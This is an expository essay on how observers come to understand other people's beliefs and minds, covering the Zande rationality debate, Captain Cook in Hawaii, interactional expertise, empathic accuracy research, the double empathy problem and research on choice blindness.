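Winch's last premise is that Zande ideas about witchcraft are not a theory by which the Azande try to gain a quasi-scientific understanding of the world. Part of his evidence is their indifference to the clan argument, because people with such a theory would want to repair it. He concludes that the person who has misunderstood is "the European, obsessed with pressing Zande thought where it would not naturally go".

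Winch thought the rites might instead express an attitude to how much of life is beyond our control, and give people a way to deal with resentment and go on living together. He compared them to Christian prayer. Someone who prays for a sick friend and adds "if it be Thy will" wouldn't count the friend's death as a failed experiment.

The premise about the Azande is probably the weakest. The Azande asked the oracle practical questions and acted on the answers, and their use of a second chicken is hard to explain if nobody cared whether the first had given the right answer. They also had explanations ready for when the oracle proved wrong. Hanson, in *Understanding in Philosophical Anthropology* (1970), calls these "secondary elaborations", a term from the anthropologist Robin Horton, and observes that they leave the general belief untouched. But people who explain away a wrong answer evidently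 think the oracle is supposed to give right ones. Magic might express an attitude and also be an attempt to find out who is making one's child ill.

Winch is more convincing about the contradiction. The clan argument goes by small steps, from a witch to his son and from the son to the grandson, until it reaches cousins whom nobody suspects. The ancient puzzle of the heap works the same way. Taking one grain of sand from a heap always leaves a heap, yet if we go on long enough there is no heap left. Most of us accept each step but reject the conclusion, and perhaps the Azande were being no less reasonable. *Partial Structures and the Logic of Azande* (2011) describes how relativists nevertheless used the case to argue that even logic varies between cultures, though a conversation about inheritance is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

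### Objections from MacIntyre and Lukes

Winch was replying to the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who held that when people accept certain standards as rational, explaining why begins with the fact that the standards are rational. An observer who wants to know why accountants add up columns the way they do can start by pointing out that their way is correct. If they all made the same mistake, the observer would look for a different sort of explanation, perhaps a misprint in a textbook. So an observer who refuses to judge whether a belief is reasonable doesn't know what kind of explanation to look for.

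MacIntyre later added a historical objection. In seventeenth-century Scotland, people who had grown up with a belief in witchcraft began to ask whether witches existed. If standards of reality belong to a way of life, it is hard to say which way of life this question belonged to. MacIntyre argued that these people could compare the alternatives available to them and draw from the comparison a standard that belonged to neither side.

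Winch replied to the original argument by saying that MacIntyre had taken the word "rational" for granted. A European who says that certain standards simply are rational is using his own concept, and the difficulty was how that concept applies to people who live differently. Winch thought the observer should extend the concept until he can see what makes sense in Zande life. He denied that this made truth a matter of opinion, and said that giving up the idea that beliefs must be checkable against something independent would lead to an extreme relativism full of paradoxes. He also thought that all human societies must come to terms with birth, death and sexual relations, which gives an observer a starting point.

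Steven Lukes objected in *Some problems about rationality* (1967) that the observer could never learn Zande standards unless he and the Azande already shared some. His "rational (1)" criteria are logic and truth, understood as correspondence to reality. Any people with a language must have these criteria, because without them we would have no grounds for attributing beliefs to anyone. For example, an observer can't tell that a man has denied something unless the man also treats denying it as incompatible with affirming it. "Rational (2)" criteria depend on context and include what a group accepts as a sound way of reaching a conclusion or as a good reason, such as whether a chicken's death is a good reason to suspect one's neighbour.

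Winch had already conceded that people must be consistent in some sense, so he and Lukes are closer than their rhetoric suggests. They disagree about whether this shared minimum is a sufficient basis for criticising anybody. Lukes thinks it is, because it lets an observer see how people could criticise their own beliefs, or why they never do. Evans-Pritchard had asked why the Azande don't see that their magic is futile, which Lukes considered a legitimate question, and found twenty-two reasons.

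Mounce (1973) worried that on Winch's view a practice can be irrational only if it perverts another practice. That would protect a great deal of nonsense from criticism, including some of our own. Both sides also tended to speak as if the Azande had a single standard. Geschiere, in *Rereading Witchcraft, oracles, and magic among the Azande, fifty-five years later*, contrasts Evans-Pritchard's picture of witchcraft as a system that brought order with more recent research, which stresses uncertainty and disorder. If people were often unsure what to think about witchcraft, an observer who reports one settled standard makes their thinking seem more orderly than it was.

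The two sides are partly answering different questions. Winch is right that an observer who wants to understand why a man poisons a chicken has to learn what an oracle is and what people do with its answers, and that comparing the oracle with a laboratory too soon will mislead him. Whether the oracle's answers are correct is a separate question, but the Azande ask it themselves, so an observer who asks it is hardly imposing a foreign concern.

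### Whether the Hawaiians took Captain Cook for a god

In late 1778 James Cook's two ships arrived off Hawaii during the Makahiki, a festival that celebrated the return of the god Lono from a distant land called Kahiki. The ships sailed clockwise round the island, the same direction in which the priests carried Lono's image. When Cook came ashore, the Hawaiians wrapped him in cloth, had him hold out his arms, and gave him a stinking pig to eat. He left, but a damaged mast forced him back, and this time people were hostile. After somebody stole a boat, Cook went ashore with his men to take the king hostage, and a crowd killed him.

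The American anthropologist Marshall Sahlins holds that the Hawaiians took Captain Cook for a form of the god Lono. The Sri Lankan anthropologist Gananath Obeyesekere replied that this is a European myth about how natives see white men. Lukes uses their dispute to test Winch's ideas.

Sahlins cites the timing and route of Cook's visit, the rites, and what Hawaiians said, did in ritual and told in myths from 1779 into the 1830s. In his reading, Hawaiian gods came from beyond the horizon and could appear in many forms, including a sweet potato, so a foreigner arriving by sea at the right season could plausibly be one of them. He argues that Cook's return out of season then made him a threat to the king, and that his death completed the ritual.

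Obeyesekere points out that the canoe the Hawaiians floated for Lono in the festival was tiny, and that nobody could confuse it with two large ships. He adds that Cook did not look Polynesian or speak their language, and that they knew he came from "Britannee". He thinks the ceremony installed Cook as a chief, and that the Hawaiians killed him because feeding the crews had used up their supplies. The sailors' journals and later Hawaiian texts report that the Hawaiians thought Cook divine, but Obeyesekere suspects European mythmaking in the journals and missionary influence in the Hawaiian texts.

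Obeyesekere's argument relies heavily on what he finds hard to believe, and Sahlins objects that this substitutes our good sense for the Hawaiians'. The objection is fair, because if Lono was a foreigner, Cook's being foreign is no evidence that he wasn't Lono. Lukes compares Obeyesekere's approach to Davidson's principle of charity, which Lukes had once recommended to anthropologists. He says the dispute convinced him that he had been wrong to recommend it, because an observer keen to find agreement will translate anything strange into something familiar.

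But Lukes rejects Sahlins's conclusion that different cultures have different rationalities. Nothing in Sahlins's evidence shows that Hawaiians couldn't draw inferences or recognise a man when they saw one. Sahlins himself says that Cook was still Cook even as a manifestation of the god.

That remark also shows why some of the evidence can't settle the question. English speakers translate the Hawaiian word *akua* as "god", and to someone raised on the Bible, no one except Jesus is both God and a man. But if an *akua* can take the form of a particular man, then proof that the Hawaiians knew Cook was a man from Britain doesn't count against Sahlins.

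Better evidence would be something the two accounts predict differently. If Hawaiians used the same cloth, posture and pig to install a chief, the rites fit both accounts, but if they used them only for Lono's image, Sahlins is probably right. Journal entries written independently by several sailors on the day would be better evidence than anything published in London after the legend had begun. A Hawaiian text would be harder to attribute to missionaries if it contained ritual details they didn't know. But both men accept that Hawaiians differed among themselves. The priests of Lono had good reasons to insist that Cook was Lono, and could make everybody else bring offerings. A farmer who handed over a pig may have believed this too, or may have wanted to avoid a dispute with the priests.

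### People who say nobody can know another's mind

An observer who tries to learn other people's concepts assumes that they have something like his concept of a motive. In a number of Pacific societies, people say, or act as though they think, that nobody can know what goes on in another person's mind. Robbins and Rumsey (2008), introducing a set of papers on the opacity of other minds, proposed that members of these societies hold this as a doctrine. According to Duranti (2015), in *The Anthropology of Intentions*, Robbins and Rumsey argued that the doctrine affects how people deal with each other.

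People who say this may mean it as a statement of fact, which would seem to count against interpretive understanding, because whole societies have concluded that it can't be done. Or they may be stating a rule of conduct. In many places it is rude, or politically dangerous, to say aloud what somebody else is thinking, much as English speakers resent being told "You're only saying that because you're tired". A person can follow such a rule and still guess privately at his neighbour's plans. To find out which they mean, an observer could watch whether people who profess the doctrine anticipate one another's deceptions or take precautions against a rival.

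A researcher who asks one villager why another left the feast may be told "I don't know". She shouldn't infer that the man left for no reason or that nobody has a theory about why. She would do better to ask him. She should also be careful about treating his private motive as the real meaning of the act. Where people hold someone responsible for the effects of his act rather than his intentions, an account that focuses on his intentions may reflect the observer's interests more than the participants'.

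### Living with people, asking them and reporting back

Winch told one critic that he was not advocating any particular procedure. Researchers have had to find procedures for themselves, and mostly use three.

In participant observation, the researcher lives with the people she studies, learns their language, joins in their work and writes down each day what happened. She learns much of what she knows by making mistakes and being corrected. Evans-Pritchard kept a supply of oracle poison for his household and neighbours and ran his affairs by its decisions, which he found as satisfactory a way to manage a home as any other he knew. He could hardly have learned that from an interview. But a researcher sees only what her hosts let her see, in one place over a few seasons, and people behave differently when a stranger is taking notes. Geertz says that ethnographers have access only to the small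 part of social life that their informants can help them understand.

She may also get so used to the place that she stops noticing things. The Russian literary theorist Mikhail Bakhtin thought an outsider should value his position for this reason. In a 1970 reply to the magazine *Novy Mir*, he rejected the idea that to understand a foreign culture one should forget one's own and see the world entirely through foreign eyes. He thought an outsider can ask questions about a culture that its members never raised, just as other people can see the whole of a person's face when he can't. Lee asked what the insults were for, and got an answer that perhaps no Ju/'hoansi child had ever needed to hear. Outsiders can also ask useless questions, and Winch thought Evans-Pritchard's question about clans was one.

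Interviews let the researcher ask directly and hear from people she wouldn't otherwise meet, but her questions already contain her own concepts. If she asks a Zande "Why do you believe in witchcraft?", she is asking him to defend a doctrine, when he may only ever have wondered who was harming his family. Most people will answer almost any question a polite visitor asks. It helps to ask several people separately about a particular event, in the words they used at the time.

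Researchers can also take their finished interpretation back to the participants and ask what is wrong with it. This is a stricter test than Schutz's postulate of adequacy. Lee could have told Tomazo his theory that the insults were about the tobacco. If Tomazo had laughed, Lee would have had some reason to doubt it. But participants may agree only out of courtesy, particularly when the researcher controls something they want, as Lee did with the tobacco. They may also reject a correct account because it is unflattering, or fail to recognise themselves in the researcher's terminology. Participants also disagree with one another, and a priest of Lono and the farmer with the pig might have judged Sahlins's book very differently. Checking is most useful when participants correct something specific, such as who was at the meeting or what a word means, and least useful when they are asked to approve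 the whole interpretation.

### When the people studied read the study

Social scientists, unlike chemists, study subjects who can read about themselves. In *New Rules of Sociological Method* (1976), the British sociologist Anthony Giddens called the resulting two-way interpretation the double hermeneutic. As Schutz had said, social scientists interpret a world that its members have already interpreted. Giddens stressed that the members also take up the scientists' concepts, use them to understand themselves, and then act differently.

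People use concepts and findings from social science in their own lives. They say that a colleague has charisma, a word that Weber brought into general use from theology. Couples marry knowing roughly how many marriages end in divorce, and some sign a prenuptial agreement because of it. A sociologist who later studies their marriage will find earlier sociologists' statistics among their reasons.

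This makes participants' agreement harder to interpret. If people confirm a researcher's account ten years after she published it, she may have been right all along, or they may have learned it from her book. Obeyesekere suspects something similar happened in Hawaii, where people could have heard from missionaries that their grandparents worshipped Cook and then repeated it as their own tradition. An observer can sometimes tell which happened by finding testimony from before the account reached the participants, or from some who never came across it. Reading an account can also make it less true. A proud young hunter who learns that the insults are only a custom for keeping him humble may find them easier to ignore.

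### Passing as an insider

The sociologist Harry Collins spent many years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves. He couldn't do their experiments, but he became so fluent in their language that, according to Physics World's *Spot the physicist*, he could essentially pass as one of them. He and Robert Evans call this ability interactional expertise. People who can also do the work have contributory expertise.

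They measured it by adapting the parlour game on which Alan Turing based his test for machines. A judge who belongs to a group puts written questions to two hidden people. One is a member of the group answering honestly, and the other is an outsider pretending to be a member. The judge then decides which is which. If the judges do no better than guessing, the outsiders have passed.

In *Experiments with interactional expertise*, Collins, Evans, Ribeiro and colleagues (2006) tried this with colour-blind people who pretended to see colours normally. The judges, who had normal colour vision, couldn't pick out the pretenders. Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) summarises the result as showing that people can't detect colour blindness just from talking about colour. The researchers also had people without perfect pitch, the ability to name a note on hearing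 it, pretend to have it. Judges with perfect pitch could usually pick them out.

Both groups of pretenders lacked the experience they were describing, so that lack can't explain why only one group failed. Collins and colleagues explain the difference by socialisation. A colour-blind person grows up among people who often talk about colours, and learns from them that tomatoes are red, that some reds clash with some pinks, and what people say about sunsets. Perfect pitch is rare, and most people never hear two people who have it discuss what it is like. The same reasoning suggests that sighted people should find it difficult to pass as blind, since most have spent little time listening to blind people talk about their lives, whereas blind people constantly hear sighted people talk.

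The result matters for Nagel's argument about experience in "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" A colour-blind man can learn from conversation what other people mean by a garish tie, predict who will wear one and explain why somebody refused to, without ever having seen the colours clash. He still doesn't know what the tie looks like to them, and the game can't show that he does, because it tests only what he writes.

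Passing also depends on the judge. A judge who asks dull questions will be easy to fool, and a pretender who studies the likely questions may pass without understanding much. A judge's failure to tell two people apart is also weak evidence that they are alike unless the researchers have run enough games to detect a modest difference. *Clarifying interactional and contributory expertise* (2014) calls the distinction useful but criticizes Collins and Evans for using it inconsistently and with needless vagueness. Rodrigo Ribeiro and Francisco Lima also question whether talk can replace practice to the extent the theory requires. Collins and Evans reject their criticism in *A thousand words is worth a picture* (2016).

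An observer can also be fluent in a group's concepts without knowing why one of its members did something on a particular occasion. Collins could discuss detectors with any physicist in the field. If one of them had suddenly switched a detector off, Collins would have known what the switch did and what sort of reasons a physicist might have for touching it, but he would have needed to ask which reason this physicist had.

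## How accurately people read one another's thoughts

An observer who shares a person's language and concepts can still be wrong about what that person is thinking or feeling. To find out how often this happens, psychologists compare what observers infer with what the person reports. They call the level of agreement "empathic accuracy". The name is a little misleading, because someone can infer thoughts accurately without any sympathy for the other person. Schroeder, Husman and Hodges (2025), in *Inferential accuracy in classroom contexts*, give the example of a poker player who uses the skill to take an opponent's money.

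### From a recording to a score

The American psychologist William Ickes and his colleagues introduced the most common method of measuring this accuracy in 1990. *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links* (Hodges, Kezer and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. Researchers film someone, the target, in a conversation. She then watches the recording, which stops either where she remembers having a thought or at fixed intervals. At each stop she writes down what she was thinking or feeling. An observer watches the same recording and, at the same stops, writes down his best guess at what she was thinking or feeling. He may be the person she was talking to, or a stranger who sees the recording months later.

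Independent judges then score each guess against her report (the criterion). On the three-point version of the scale, they give 0 if the content is different, 1 if it is similar but not the same, and 2 if it is essentially the same. The observer's score is the percentage of possible points he earned.

Suppose Nora and Paul argue about an expensive bicycle he has bought, and the recording stops five times:

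| Stop | What Nora says she was thinking | What Paul guesses | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | He should have asked me before spending that much | She thinks I should have asked her first | 2 |
| 2 | Can the camera see the hole in my jumper? | She is angry about the bicycle | 0 |
| 3 | Now we can't afford to go away in August | She is worried about money | 1 |
| 4 | He looks tired | She thinks I'm not listening | 0 |
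| 5 | My father used to hide bills from my mother | She wants me to sell it | 0 |

Paul earns 3 points out of 10, or 30 per cent. He loses as much for missing her thought about the jumper as for missing the one about her father, although the jumper has nothing to do with the quarrel and her father may be the reason she is so upset. The score doesn't reflect how much each thought would have helped him understand her.

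Real couples tend to do worse than Paul. In *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples*, Hinnekens, Vanhee and colleagues (2016) filmed 155 couples in Belgium during an eleven-minute discussion of something they disagreed about. The couples had been together for twelve years on average. The recording stopped every 90 seconds, and each partner wrote down a thought and a feeling of their own and then guessed the other's. For thoughts, the men earned 20.33 per cent of the possible points and the women 19.27 per cent. For feelings, both earned between 21 and 22 per cent. The best man scored 55 per cent on thoughts and the best woman 48 per cent, and at least one man and one woman scored zero.

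A man who scores 20 per cent overall has missed between 60 and 80 per cent of his guesses, because a partly right guess gets half credit. With five guesses, for example, he can score 20 per cent by getting one exactly right and missing four, or by getting two partly right and missing three. A missed guess may still be true in another sense. Nora may well want Paul to sell the bicycle, although she wasn't thinking about that at the fifth stop.

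Nora could have been thinking about almost anything, so a random guess would hardly ever match. A score of 20 per cent is therefore not as poor as it would be on a true-or-false test, where guessing gets half the answers right. It would be fairer to compare each of Paul's guesses with what Nora reported at other stops. If his guesses matched those reports just as well, he would know what the quarrel was about but not how her thoughts changed during it.

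### Strangers, friends and partners

The lowest scores come from *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words* (Hodges and Kezer, 2021), in which 326 White American students guessed the thoughts of men from the Middle East whom they had never met. The average score was 9 per cent, lower than in earlier studies. The researchers suggest that the students knew little about the men's lives, sometimes had trouble with their accents, and may have avoided guesses that could look prejudiced. The scores of 9 per cent for strangers and 20 per cent for partners don't show that partners read each other about twice as well, because the judges in this study used a scale from 0 to 3 and the students were watching other people's conversations.

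Comparisons within the same study are more reliable. According to Schroeder and colleagues, these comparisons show that friends infer a person's thoughts better than strangers do, and that observers generally improve as they see more of someone. But partners may also have reasons to avoid reading each other's thoughts accurately. In an experiment that Hodges and colleagues describe, couples discussed how attractive other people were, and those whose relationships were threatened by the discussion were less accurate about their partner's thoughts. *Messenger-based assessment of empathic accuracy in couples’ smartphone communication* (2025) notes that recent studies have not fully confirmed that people avoid accuracy in this way.

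Researchers have had little success finding people who are good at reading others' thoughts in general. Hodges and colleagues report that few traits reliably go with high scores, and that scores are unrelated to results on common tests of reading faces and gestures. Few kinds of training help, except perhaps telling observers how they did. Hodges and Kezer found no difference between men and women. Some of what looks like an observer's skill may be knowledge of one kind of person. A nurse, for example, might be good at guessing what patients are thinking but not what bankers are thinking.

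Accuracy also depends heavily on what the observer has to infer. In another method, the target watches the recording and turns a dial to show how positive or negative she felt. The observer turns a dial to show how he thinks she felt, and the score is the correlation between the two sets of ratings. In *Do you feel me?*, Cheang, Skjevling and colleagues (2024) used a version of this method in which people rated how strongly a narrator was feeling an emotion. For sad stories told by narrators who were not autistic, the correlation averaged .91. An observer can evidently follow the rise and fall of a feeling very well and still have little idea what the person is thinking. In the one study Hodges and colleagues know of that used both methods, people's scores on the two were uncorrelated.

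### Words carry most of it

In experiments, a person's words help observers work out what she is thinking much more than her body language does. Yet people often watch the face and hands. Sara Hodges says that in twenty-five years of conversations about this research, people repeatedly asked her about body language and never about listening to the words. Hodges and Kezer describe one experiment in which some observers saw and heard the target, some only heard her, and some saw her with the sound filtered so that they couldn't make out her words. The first two groups did about equally well, and both did better than the third.

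In 2007 Hall and Schmid Mast repeated the comparison and added a group who had only a transcript. These observers did worse than those who heard the recording but better than those who saw it without the words. Those who heard the recording may have done better than the transcript group because tone of voice helps, or only because a transcript is harder to take in.

Hodges and Kezer then measured how much observers used what they heard. They filmed interviews with nine male students from countries including Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Iran. The interviewer asked each man to describe himself, the country he grew up in, and the differences he saw between women's roles there and in America. Each of the 326 observers watched clips from four interviews. Judges rated how closely each guess about a man's thoughts matched what he had said aloud, and the guesses that stayed closer to his words were more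 accurate.

On average, the nine men's thoughts matched their words quite poorly, at 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 3. One man said aloud that he didn't like to describe himself, but reported that he had been thinking about an idea he'd had recently, "don't follow yourself". Staying close to the words helped strangers infer a man's thoughts most when he was saying what he thought, but it still helped somewhat when he mostly wasn't, since people often think about something close to what they are talking about and strangers have few better clues to their thoughts.

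All these targets were being interviewed or having a conversation, which gives words an advantage. Weber's woodcutter says nothing while he swings the axe, so these experiments can't show how well anyone would guess his thoughts. They suggest, though, that an observer would learn more by talking to him than by studying his expression.

### Stereotypes that turned out to help

Hodges and Kezer expected stereotypes to make observers less accurate. An earlier study of new mothers had found that observers did better when they guessed stereotyped thoughts, such as that a mother was short of sleep or loved her baby, but those stereotypes are mostly true and kind. Hodges and Kezer chose Middle Eastern men because they thought American stereotypes of these men were hostile and often false, and because many Americans know nobody from the region who could correct those stereotypes.

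To identify the stereotypes, the researchers asked sixty other students how a stereotypical Middle Eastern man would answer each interview question, and collected about sixty themes. Judges then rated how closely each observer's guesses matched the themes. Again, the more stereotyped guesses were more accurate.

The content of the themes probably explains why. Eight research assistants later classed 25 of them as neutral, 18 as negative and 16 as positive, and thought only nine were distinctive of Middle Eastern men. Many were reasonable guesses about almost anybody, such as that a man's best childhood memories are of playing with friends. The interviewer had also asked about subjects the stereotypes cover, such as food and religion, so an observer who guessed that a man was missing the food at home could easily be right, especially if the man had just mentioned it.

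The result fits Schutz's view that we mostly understand strangers as types, but it doesn't show that stereotypes are a good guide to people. A type helps only as far as it is true, so stereotyped guesses should fail when the stereotype is false, when the person doesn't fit it, or when he is thinking about something it doesn't cover, such as his exam results. In the study of new mothers, stereotyped guesses did best when the mother's thought was stereotyped too. Hodges and Kezer found the same pattern only when they left the use of the men's words out of the analysis.

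The study also doesn't show that using stereotypes makes observers more accurate. Those who made stereotyped guesses may simply have known a little more about the region. In an unpublished experiment with the new mothers, telling people to use their stereotypes did not improve their scores. Hodges and Kezer advise against using stereotypes, since this can reinforce prejudice and make people feel that nobody sees them as individuals. They would rather Americans learned more about the Middle East and befriended people from there.

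### Misreading in both directions

For decades, most psychologists attributed autistic people's social difficulties to a reduced ability to work out what others think and feel. Rum and Perry (2020), in *Empathic Accuracy in Clinical Populations*, reviewed 34 studies and concluded that empathic accuracy is lower in autistic people. They also recommended studying people with clinical conditions as targets, not only as observers.

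In 2012 the British sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, argued that autistic and non-autistic people have trouble understanding each other because they experience the world differently. He called this the double empathy problem, and *The social self* quotes his description of it as "a breakdown in mutual understanding (that can happen between any two people)". If he is right, non-autistic people should misread autistic people too. A study in which autistic observers guess only the thoughts of non-autistic targets can't distinguish his theory from the theory that autistic people have a general difficulty reading others, because both predict that they will do badly. Researchers need observers and targets from both groups. If the difficulty is general, autistic observers should do worse with everyone, but if the trouble is a mismatch, each group should do best with its own members.

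The early experiments gave Milton's idea some support. Cheang and colleagues describe a series in which non-autistic people watched silent videos of someone hearing a joke or a story, receiving compliments or being kept waiting. The viewers found it harder to tell which was happening when the person in the video was autistic. In an experiment by Edey and colleagues, autistic and non-autistic people moved two triangles to show one mocking, coaxing, seducing or surprising the other. Non-autistic observers understood the animations made by non-autistic people better, while autistic observers understood both kinds about equally well.

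In 2020, Catherine Crompton and others ran a third experiment, which drew the most attention. They had 72 people pass a story along in chains, as in the game of telephone. Chains of autistic people kept as many details as chains of non-autistic people, while mixed chains lost details faster.

In *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people*, Crompton, Foster and colleagues (2025) repeated this with 311 people in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas, and the mixed chains did no worse than the others. The scores for the fictional story were about eight times more probable if the type of chain made no difference than if it did, and those for a factual passage about 125 times. The autistic chains again did about as well overall as the non-autistic ones, although they lost details of the fictional story slightly faster, which the researchers had not predicted. Crompton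 and colleagues suggest that the larger group's greater variety in age, background and IQ may have hidden the effect of autism. They also note that retelling a passage is simpler than a real conversation. A person can repeat a story accurately without noticing that the teller is bored, so the experiment tests communication more than mind reading.

Later runs of the triangle experiment have had mixed results. Schuster, Okamoto and colleagues (2025), in *A cross-cultural examination of bi-directional mentalising in autistic and non-autistic adults*, ran it with 97 people in Britain and Japan. British non-autistic observers again had more trouble with animations by autistic people, but in Japan the groups did not differ. People in Japan may show less of what they feel through movement, which would make moving triangles a poor test there. The groups also differed on animations that showed only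 actions, so the task may not measure mind reading in particular.

Cheang and colleagues asked 81 people from the general population to track the emotions of autistic and non-autistic narrators. The average correlation was lower for autistic narrators' sadness (.86, against .91 for non-autistic narrators) and happiness (.78, against .87), but did not differ reliably for anger, fear or neutral stories. There were only two narrators of each kind, so the result may reflect how those two autistic people happened to tell a story. The preprint *Communication Efficiency in Autism is Unaffected by Neurotype Match* studied 62 adults in pairs and found no difference in communication efficiency between autistic, non-autistic and mixed pairs.

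Livingston and colleagues (2024) object in *The double empathy problem* that the double empathy idea is poorly defined and that researchers confuse it with several others. The experiments support this objection, since they measure things as different as rapport, retelling a story and recognising mockery in a triangle's movements. If all of these count as evidence for the theory, some result will nearly always support it. *In Defense of the Double Empathy Problem Hypothesis* (Bollen and van Grunsven, 2025) replies that autism research urgently needs an alternative to its mainstream approach.

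Non-autistic people seem to misread autistic people in several kinds of task, at least in Britain, so it is unfair to blame the autistic person whenever a conversation goes wrong. There is much weaker evidence that autistic people read each other especially well. They may not need to, if they read people in general better than older studies suggested. Steigman (2026) reports in *When We Misread Autistic People* that autistic people understood others' emotions as well as non-autistic people did in a study based on real emotional stories.

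### Feeling understood

In a survey by Sheppard, Webb and Wilkinson (2023), *Mindreading beliefs in same- and cross-neurotype interactions*, autistic and non-autistic people each said they were better at reading members of their own group. But such self-reports are poor evidence of accuracy. In the couples' experiment on perspective taking, people's confidence was almost unrelated to how well they had guessed. The 2026 preprint *Nuances of Double Empathy in Autistic and Non-Autistic People*, which used recordings like those in Ickes's method, found only partial support for Milton's idea. Non-autistic observers reported feeling more empathy than autistic observers did, whichever group the target belonged to.

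The person being interpreted may be no better than the observer at judging whether the observer has understood them. According to *Messenger-based assessment*, the link between feeling understood and actually being understood varies from study to study. People may feel understood because the other person is friendly. In *Interpersonal sensemaking and cooperation in investigative interviews* (2025), participants rated how well the interviewer understood them at 5.46 on average when the interview was cooperative and 1.90 when it was competitive. These ratings don't show whether the cooperative interviewer understood any more.

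Perceived understanding and accuracy sometimes go together. *Spoken disagreement is more constructive than written disagreement* (2026) compared people who discussed a topic aloud with people who did so in writing. The medium affected how much understanding they perceived. At one university, the researchers also compared people's beliefs about their partner's attitude with the attitude the partner reported, and those who had spoken were more accurate. However, a person's attitude to a topic is easier to learn than a passing thought, because a partner will usually state it.

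Riehm (2026), in *The Interpersonal ELIZA Effect*, tries to explain how somebody can feel deeply understood for months by a partner who understands very little. The name comes from ELIZA, a 1966 program that turned what people typed into questions like a therapist's. Its author, Joseph Weizenbaum, reported that people treated it as if it had insight. Riehm distinguishes felt understanding from demonstrated understanding, which requires the partner to say something about the other person that is specific enough to be wrong. For example, one partner might say that the other went quiet because a remark about her brother had hurt her, and she could reply that the reason was something else. "You are someone who needs honesty" is too general to count, because it would suit nearly anyone.

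Such corrections normally keep people's sense of being understood roughly in line with how well they are understood. Riehm thinks this stops happening with two kinds of partner. The first talks in detail about other intimate matters but hardly ever says anything definite about the person they are with. The second says definite things about that person but keeps repeating them after being corrected. Riehm predicts that in these relationships the gap between how well the person feels understood and how well the partner reads them will not shrink over time.

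The paper is theoretical and has no data, so nobody yet knows how common this is. Its condition also leaves out what people do. Suppose a man talks freely about himself and seldom comments on his wife's feelings, but takes the children out whenever she has had enough. He would meet the condition, though he may understand her well. Riehm can allow for this because he would measure the man's accuracy separately, with an adaptation of Ickes's method. A good score would count against the prediction.

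### The trouble with the target's own report

All these scores depend on what the target says she was thinking. Hodges and colleagues consider this more or less unavoidable, because nobody else has access to her thoughts. Riehm observes that although the target reports independently of the observer's guess, she may still be mistaken. If Nora was embarrassed by a thought, she may have written down something else, and Paul would get no points for guessing the real one. She may also have had three thoughts at once and written down whichever was easiest to put into words.

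Watching the recording is meant to help Nora remember what she was thinking, but she may instead infer it from what she said and how she looked. Suppose she has forgotten what she was thinking at the third stop. She sees herself frown as Paul mentions the price and concludes that she must have been worrying about money. Paul sees the same frown, hears the same words and concludes the same thing. The judges give him two points, although he and Nora have only interpreted the recording in the same way. This could also make words seem more informative than they are, since a target who is unsure what she was thinking will probably rely on what she hears herself say.

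Researchers could check for this by asking some targets to write down what they remember before seeing the recording. If observers agreed less well with those notes than with reports written while watching it, part of their apparent accuracy would come from the recording.

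## When agents are wrong about their own reasons

Ickes's method scores observers by how closely their guesses match Nora's own report. That makes sense if they are guessing what she was thinking, but it can go wrong if they are guessing why she acted. Suppose she snapped at Paul because she had slept badly, but sincerely says it was because of the bicycle. A friend who blames the bad night understands why she snapped better than she does, but would score nothing, while a friend who blames the bicycle would get full marks.

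Nora can say with some authority, and without having to work it out, that she was telling Paul off about money. Finding out what made her do it is harder. To discover that poor sleep makes her snap, she would have to compare good nights with bad ones, as anyone else would. Schutz distinguished these as in-order-to and because motives. Since the 1970s psychologists have tested how well people can identify what made them act.

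### Four identical pairs of stockings

The best-known evidence comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). Posing as consumer researchers, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position could have affected the choice, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance.

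Nisbett and Wilson argue that when people say why they did something, they are mostly judging what would plausibly make someone do it, not remembering how they decided. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people may have asked himself why people enjoy parties, then checked that the guests weren't people he disliked. If they are right, an outsider who knows the same culture should give much the same explanations as the agent.

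To test this, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows had women read an application for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five facts, including whether the applicant was attractive, whether she had spilt coffee on the interviewer's desk, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Readers rated her on four qualities and said how much each fact had influenced each rating. Because only some readers saw each fact, the researchers could calculate its real average effect. Observers who had read no application guessed how such facts would influence their own judgements.

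| Rating | Correlation of readers' explanations with observers' guesses | Correlation of readers' explanations with real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .99 | .94 |
| Liking | .89 | −.31 |
| Sympathy for clients | .84 | .14 |
| Flexibility | .77 | .11 |

Readers were right about what influenced their ratings of intelligence, where everybody knows that good marks should count, but the observers were just as accurate (.98). On the other three ratings, the readers' explanations had little to do with what had actually influenced them but still resembled the observers' guesses.

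These figures are less precise than they look, because each correlation compares only five facts. They are also averages, so if the spilt coffee made one reader like the applicant more and another less, both could report this correctly even though the average effect was zero. Critics who reanalysed the data concluded that the readers had some access to their own thinking.

Another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments is open to similar doubt. Students who had memorised the words "ocean" and "moon" together were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. They almost never mentioned the word pair, and said that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it. Across eight such cues, the share of expected answers rose from 10 to 20 per cent. So about half the students who gave those answers would have given them anyway, and for them "my mother uses it" may have been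 the true reason.

### Reasons for a choice nobody made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch individuals giving false explanations. They showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and, for some pairs, asked for the reasons for the choice. For three of the fifteen pairs, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

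People noticed 13 per cent of the switches at the time. Including switches they said in a later interview that they had noticed, the total was at most 26 per cent. They noticed no more switches when the two faces looked very different, but somewhat more when they could take as long as they liked to choose. The researchers call this effect choice blindness.

Those who missed the switch explained their choice with as much confidence, emotion and detail as people who were holding the photograph they had picked. Some explanations were certainly false. For example, someone who had chosen a blonde woman might say he liked her dark hair. Others fitted only the original face, as when someone praised a smile while looking at a solemn woman. Much of what people said could have applied to either photograph.

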